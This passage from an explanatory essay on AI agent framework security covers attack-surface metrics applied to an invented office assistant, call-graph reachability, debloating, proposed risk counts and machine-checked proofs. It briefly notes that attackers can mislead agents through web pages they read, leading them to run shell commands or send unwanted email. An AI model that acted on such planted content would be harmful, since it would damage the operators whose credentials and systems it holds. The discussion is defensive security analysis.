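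Supporters of small frameworks can fairly reply to Pirch and colleagues that somebody has to verify that the moved parts have fewer privileges and that the core checks their calls. This is hard in a codebase too large to read. Cohen told VentureBeat that with half a million lines, "nobody's reviewing that", and this lack of review undermines a common reason for trusting open-source software.

OpenClaw's documentation includes a formal threat model, but Pirch and colleagues found large gaps between the documented plans and the code. For instance, OpenClaw's security audit looked for calls to `eval` but missed them if the opening bracket was on the next line. A mistake like this is easier to notice in a program that one reviewer can read from beginning to end.

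Besides reading the code, testers can check a boundary by attacking the agent and watching what happens, which works on a program of any size. The team found most of the weaknesses in its table this way. Tests can't show that no other route exists, so it is still valuable for the code that enforces the boundary to be small and readable.

Code size matters much less inside an isolated container. If a container has no keys, no network access and only one shared folder, a flaw in a 50,000-line document reader inside it can damage little beyond that folder. A reviewer with one afternoon to check NanoClaw should therefore begin with container-runner.ts, which starts each container and connects its credentials, and with the rules for sharing folders.

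## What would measure the attack surface better?

An agent can gain a dangerous ability without any change in its line or package counts. In the 2000s, Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing proposed a more direct measure of attack surface. They designed it for ordinary programs such as mail servers, but it adapts fairly well to agents.

### The Manadhata and Wing metric

Most attacks involve sending data into a system or taking data out of it. Manadhata and Wing therefore count three kinds of resource that an attacker could use. Entry and exit points are the functions that receive data from outside the program or send data out of it. Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, through which outsiders reach those functions. Untrusted data items are files, database records and other stored data that pass between outsiders and the program.

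Each resource's weight is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights a caller needs. For example, a method that runs as administrator might have a damage potential of 5. If anyone can call it, the effort is 1 and the weight is 5, but if only a logged-in administrator can call it, the effort might be 5 and the weight 1. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on the type of data.

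The attack surface is three sums, where d is damage potential and e is effort:

(sum of d/e over methods, sum of d/e over channels, sum of d/e over data items)

Manadhata and Wing keep the sums separate because a method and a file have no common unit. One program can therefore score worse than another on methods but better on data, and the user has to decide which matters more.

The researchers tested the metric on two open-source FTP servers, which transfer files, and two IMAP servers, which provide access to email. They also worked with the business software company SAP on fitting the measurement into software development. These trials showed that people can calculate the metric for real programs, but not whether a higher score leads to more successful attacks.

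The main objection is that the weights are judgements. Most engineers would agree that an administrator's privileges are more dangerous than a guest's, but not on whether they are twice or ten times as dangerous. The metric also suits network servers better than agents, because access rights on a server are a reasonable guide to an attacker's effort. Someone attacking an agent may not need an account if they can edit a web page that the agent reads.

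### One agent in two configurations

Suppose a company builds an office assistant from one framework and 43 installed packages. The application's code includes three tools, which search an index of documents, run shell commands on the server, and send email. The shell and email tools use modules that come with Python, so they need no extra packages. A setting determines which tools the framework will run for the model.

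The assistant can only search the index in the first configuration but can use all three tools in the second. The installed files are identical apart from that setting, so both configurations have the same number of lines and the same 43 packages. The weights in the table are invented.

| Resource | Kind | Damage ÷ effort | Search only | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a message | Method | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 | 2 |
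| Search the index | Method | 2 ÷ 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Run a shell command | Method | 10 ÷ 2 | – | 5 |
| Send an email | Method | 6 ÷ 2 | – | 3 |
| Web chat | Channel | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Link to the index | Channel | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Link to the model provider | Channel | 2 ÷ 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Link to the mail server | Channel | 6 ÷ 4 | – | 1.5 |
| Indexed documents | Data | 2 ÷ 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Files on the server | Data | 8 ÷ 2 | – | 4 |

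The search-only assistant scores (3, 3, 1) and the full one scores (11, 4.5, 5). Changing one setting more than triples the methods score and multiplies the data score by five.

The full assistant has everything the search-only one has and more, so it scores higher on all three sums whatever positive weights a reviewer picks, though the exact ratios depend on those weights. Comparing an agent that can only send email with one that can only run shell commands is harder, because the weights decide which one scores higher.

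The metric can also move in the opposite direction from a line count. If the company required a person to approve each shell command, the effort might rise from 2 to 5. That would cut the shell tool's weight from 5 to 2 and the total for methods from 11 to 8, even though the approval step adds code.

Adding up the weights probably understates the danger of the full assistant. A message can do little harm if the model can only run a search in response, but it can do more if the model can also run shell commands. If this raises the damage potential of messages and indexed documents from 2 to 10, the score rises to 19 for methods and 9 for data. For agents, the metric should therefore weight each input by the most dangerous tool the model could use in response.

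### Keeping only the flaws an application can reach

Reachability analysis helps with the narrower problem of deciding which known flaws in the installed packages matter to a particular application. A tool reads the source code and builds a call graph, which records which functions each function calls. It then follows those calls from the application's entry points, such as the function that receives a message, and keeps an alert only if it reaches the flawed function.

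Published tests suggest that checking whether a project uses the flawed function removes most alerts. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, scanned 16 open-source projects in four languages and checked all 113 alerts by hand. Only nine were real, meaning that the project used the vulnerable code. The four Python projects had 28 alerts, of which four were real, all in the music organiser beets. Checking for use of the flawed function cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones.

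Two studies of Python call graphs found that projects often don't call the vulnerable code in their dependencies. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) found 36 known vulnerabilities in the dependencies of nine popular projects, and only six were reachable. *PyCG* (2021) examined projects that depended on either of two packages with serious flaws. Of 106 projects that used PyYAML, 42 called the vulnerable function. None of the 76 that used Paramiko, a library for encrypted remote connections, called its vulnerable function. The share of alerts that matter therefore varies widely between flaws.

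These studies required knowing which function was flawed, and most advisories do not name it in a form that software can read. The Go vulnerability database does name it, so Zhou and colleagues could automate the check on 12 Go projects, and the number of alerts fell from 121 to 31. Python users would need similar records before they could routinely do the same.

Call graphs for Python also tend to stop where the Python code ends, which leaves out the compiled C and C++ libraries inside many packages. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* joins a graph of the Python code to graphs of those libraries. This produced 48% fewer false alarms on average than a simpler scan, and up to 97% fewer for some libraries. Part of the reduction comes from identifying the bundled libraries more accurately, because the simpler scan ignored security fixes that Linux distributions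 had added to older versions.

### When "unreachable" code runs

An alert that a tool wrongly discards is worse than a false alarm, because nobody will look at it again. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) checked how often this could happen by running two Python programs and recording which functions ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the paper's analysis had marked 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those 123 ran. The project's own test script alone ran 86. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

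The errors came from a few missing arrows near the top of the call graph. Asciinema stores a class for each of its commands, then creates an object from whichever one the user chose. Joern, which built the graph, did not connect that choice to the classes, so everything below them seemed unreachable. Adding four arrows would have made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

Both programs are small, and Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski picked them because Joern's graph disagreed with one that people had built by hand. The error rates are therefore not typical of Python programs. But other tools miss calls too. The same paper cites a test on 39 Python projects in which PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the calls that took place. Such gaps may partly explain the low counts of reachable flaws in the earlier studies.

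Agent frameworks use the kind of code that causes these errors, such as LangGraph's lookup of tools by name. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski wrote a tiny program that picks a function from a table by name, and two releases of Joern failed to link the call. An analyzer that misses such a call in an agent could mark all of the agent's tools as unreachable.

Dynamic imports cause a similar problem. The program chooses which module to load while it runs, so the source code contains no fixed name for the analysis to follow. Sometimes the choice depends on data. For example, langchain-core's loader chooses the module based on the class named in a saved object. A program that uses plug-ins searches the machine for suitable packages and loads whatever it finds, so the loaded code can differ between two machines with the same application.

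One remedy is to report some functions as "unknown" instead of unreachable. The two researchers tried a rule that did this for functions with certain names or few connections. It recovered 62 of the 113 functions in asciinema, but none of the five security findings in code that the graph had wrongly excluded.

Reachability is still a sensible way to decide which alerts to fix first. Recording which functions run in tests or in normal use can correct some of the errors, since a function that has run is certainly reachable.

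### Removing code that nobody uses

Debloating goes further and deletes unused code. The simplest form removes dependencies a project no longer needs. *PyTrim* (2025) describes a tool that finds and removes them automatically, and gives the example of softlayer-python. Its developers had stopped using a table-printing package but left it in four configuration files, so the project still listed it as a requirement.

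More aggressive tools delete individual files. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) used such a tool on 15 containers for the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch. They ran a task in each container, such as training a model, and logged every file the task opened. The tool then deleted the rest.

Between 36% and 80% of each container was unnecessary for its task. One PyTorch container shrank from 8.52 GB to 1.74 GB. The three trimmed containers that were compared with their originals had the same accuracy. In several containers, the task used less than 1% of a 1.55 GB Nvidia library.

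The deleted files accounted for 66% to 99% of the known vulnerabilities. These percentages overstate the gain in safety, because the task never opened those files and an attacker would have had trouble triggering many of the flaws. Deleting them mainly shortens the list of alerts and leaves fewer programs for an intruder to use. Size was also a poor guide to risk in this study, since machine-learning packages contributed most of the unnecessary gigabytes, but general-purpose packages, such as the download tool curl, contributed most of the vulnerabilities.

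Trimming is only as reliable as the trial run that guides it. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) notes that such tools keep a program working on the supplied tests but don't consider the security of the remaining code. Code that handles a rare error or rejects a malformed file may never run during the trial, so it could be removed. Agents are harder to trim safely because the model selects which tools to use, and an unusual request can lead to code that no trial covered.

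File-level trimming would also have done little against the malicious startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8. Python opens such files every time it starts, so the log would have listed this one as necessary. Not installing the package at all would have kept the file out.

### Five figures to report beside size

The full Manadhata and Wing calculation takes work, and two reviewers may disagree about the weights. Framework developers and users could instead report five simple counts alongside lines of code and dependencies.

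One measure is the number of independent publishers, meaning people or organisations whose accounts can release a new version of an installed package. LangChain's 15 listed default packages have at most nine. The number of publishers reflects the risk of a stolen account better than the number of packages does.

A second count covers packages that run code at installation or when Python starts. A user can find startup files by listing the `.pth` files in the folder of installed packages. The count also includes packages installed from source archives instead of wheels, because that can run a build script.

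The third measure is a list of the credentials in the agent's process. Each entry should state what the credential allows, since a key that can only read one index is much less valuable to a thief than a cloud administrator's key. The fourth is the number of functions the model can request that have outside effects, such as sending, paying, deleting or running a command. A list is better than a count, because a developer could lower the count by merging ten functions into one.

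The last figure is the amount of code inside the isolation boundary, meaning everything that runs in the same process or container as the credentials. Unlike an ordinary line count, it falls when developers move a risky component into its own container.

The next table applies the five counts to the office assistant, again with invented numbers. In the last column, the shell and email tools run in separate containers, and only the email container holds the mail password.

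| Figure | Search only | All three tools | Shell and email isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent publishers | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Packages that run code at install or startup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credentials in the agent's process | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Functions with outside effects | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Code inside the boundary | 43 packages | 43 packages and any program the shell starts | 43 packages |

Isolation returns two of the figures to their original level. The number of functions with outside effects stays at two, because a misled model can still send an unwanted email.

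Software is only part of what the operator has to trust. In *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, the trusted computing base (TCB) also includes the model's weights, the standing instructions, the store of secrets and the system that indexes private documents. None of these would appear in a list of Python packages. The survey also proposes measures based on records of an agent's behaviour, such as an "Unsafe Action Rate". These would complement the five counts, which describe what an agent could do but not how often attackers succeed in making it misbehave. Nobody has yet tested whether agents with lower counts are compromised less often.

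### Cheaper review through machine-checked proofs

A large codebase is hard to trust partly because people can't read it all, but AI is making such code easier to check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years.

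In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must or must not do, and then a proof that the program meets it. Another program, the proof checker, examines every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model that wrote the proof sometimes makes things up. The checker is also small. This applies the old principle of economy of mechanism, since the part that people have to trust stays small while the software and its proofs can be enormous.

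The proofs in this project are enormous. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Nobody needs to read the proofs, so the difference doesn't affect how far to trust the result.

The limits of the guarantee matter more. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by using small programs to feed it huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs, about two per library. They establish that the programs will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

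Most servers have x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. But that program was statically linked, with all its code in one file, whereas a Python agent loads modules and compiled libraries as it runs.

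Proofs that a program cannot crash would help with the C and C++ libraries inside Python packages, where memory errors are common. They would not have caught any of the eight flaws in the advisories compared earlier. For example, langchain-core's loader read a secret from an environment variable without crashing, as its developers had programmed it to do. A proof could have ruled that out only if someone had first specified that loading a saved message must never reveal a secret.

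In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. A checked proof covers only the chosen specification and model of the program. They discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude translate the Claude Agent SDK into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for timing errors between parallel tasks. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, but not as evidence that the SDK is now correct.

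### Attackers can search the same code

Anthropic also warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software. The source code of the main agent frameworks is public, so attackers can search it as thoroughly as the developers can. Some code used to be partly protected by being too long or dull for people to read, but it is losing that protection.

Defenders can search for vulnerabilities before they publish a release, and they know their own configuration, which an outsider has to guess. But once they publish a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw in copies that users have not yet updated. Exact pins and update delays protect against malicious releases, but they also keep copies out of date, so they become riskier as searching gets faster.

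Better tools for finding flaws can make size matter less. In the invented example from the discussion of vulnerability density, a small framework has 10 flaws and a large one has 40. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 40% in the small framework and 87% in the large one. If better tools raise the chance for each flaw to 50%, the chance of finding at least one exceeds 99% in both frameworks, and choosing the smaller one barely reduces this risk.

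Now suppose the developers search first and remove nine-tenths of the flaws, leaving one in the small framework and four in the large one. An attacker who has a 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw has a 50% chance of success against the small framework and a 94% chance against the large one. A smaller codebase therefore helps against a capable attacker mainly when its developers have already searched it well.
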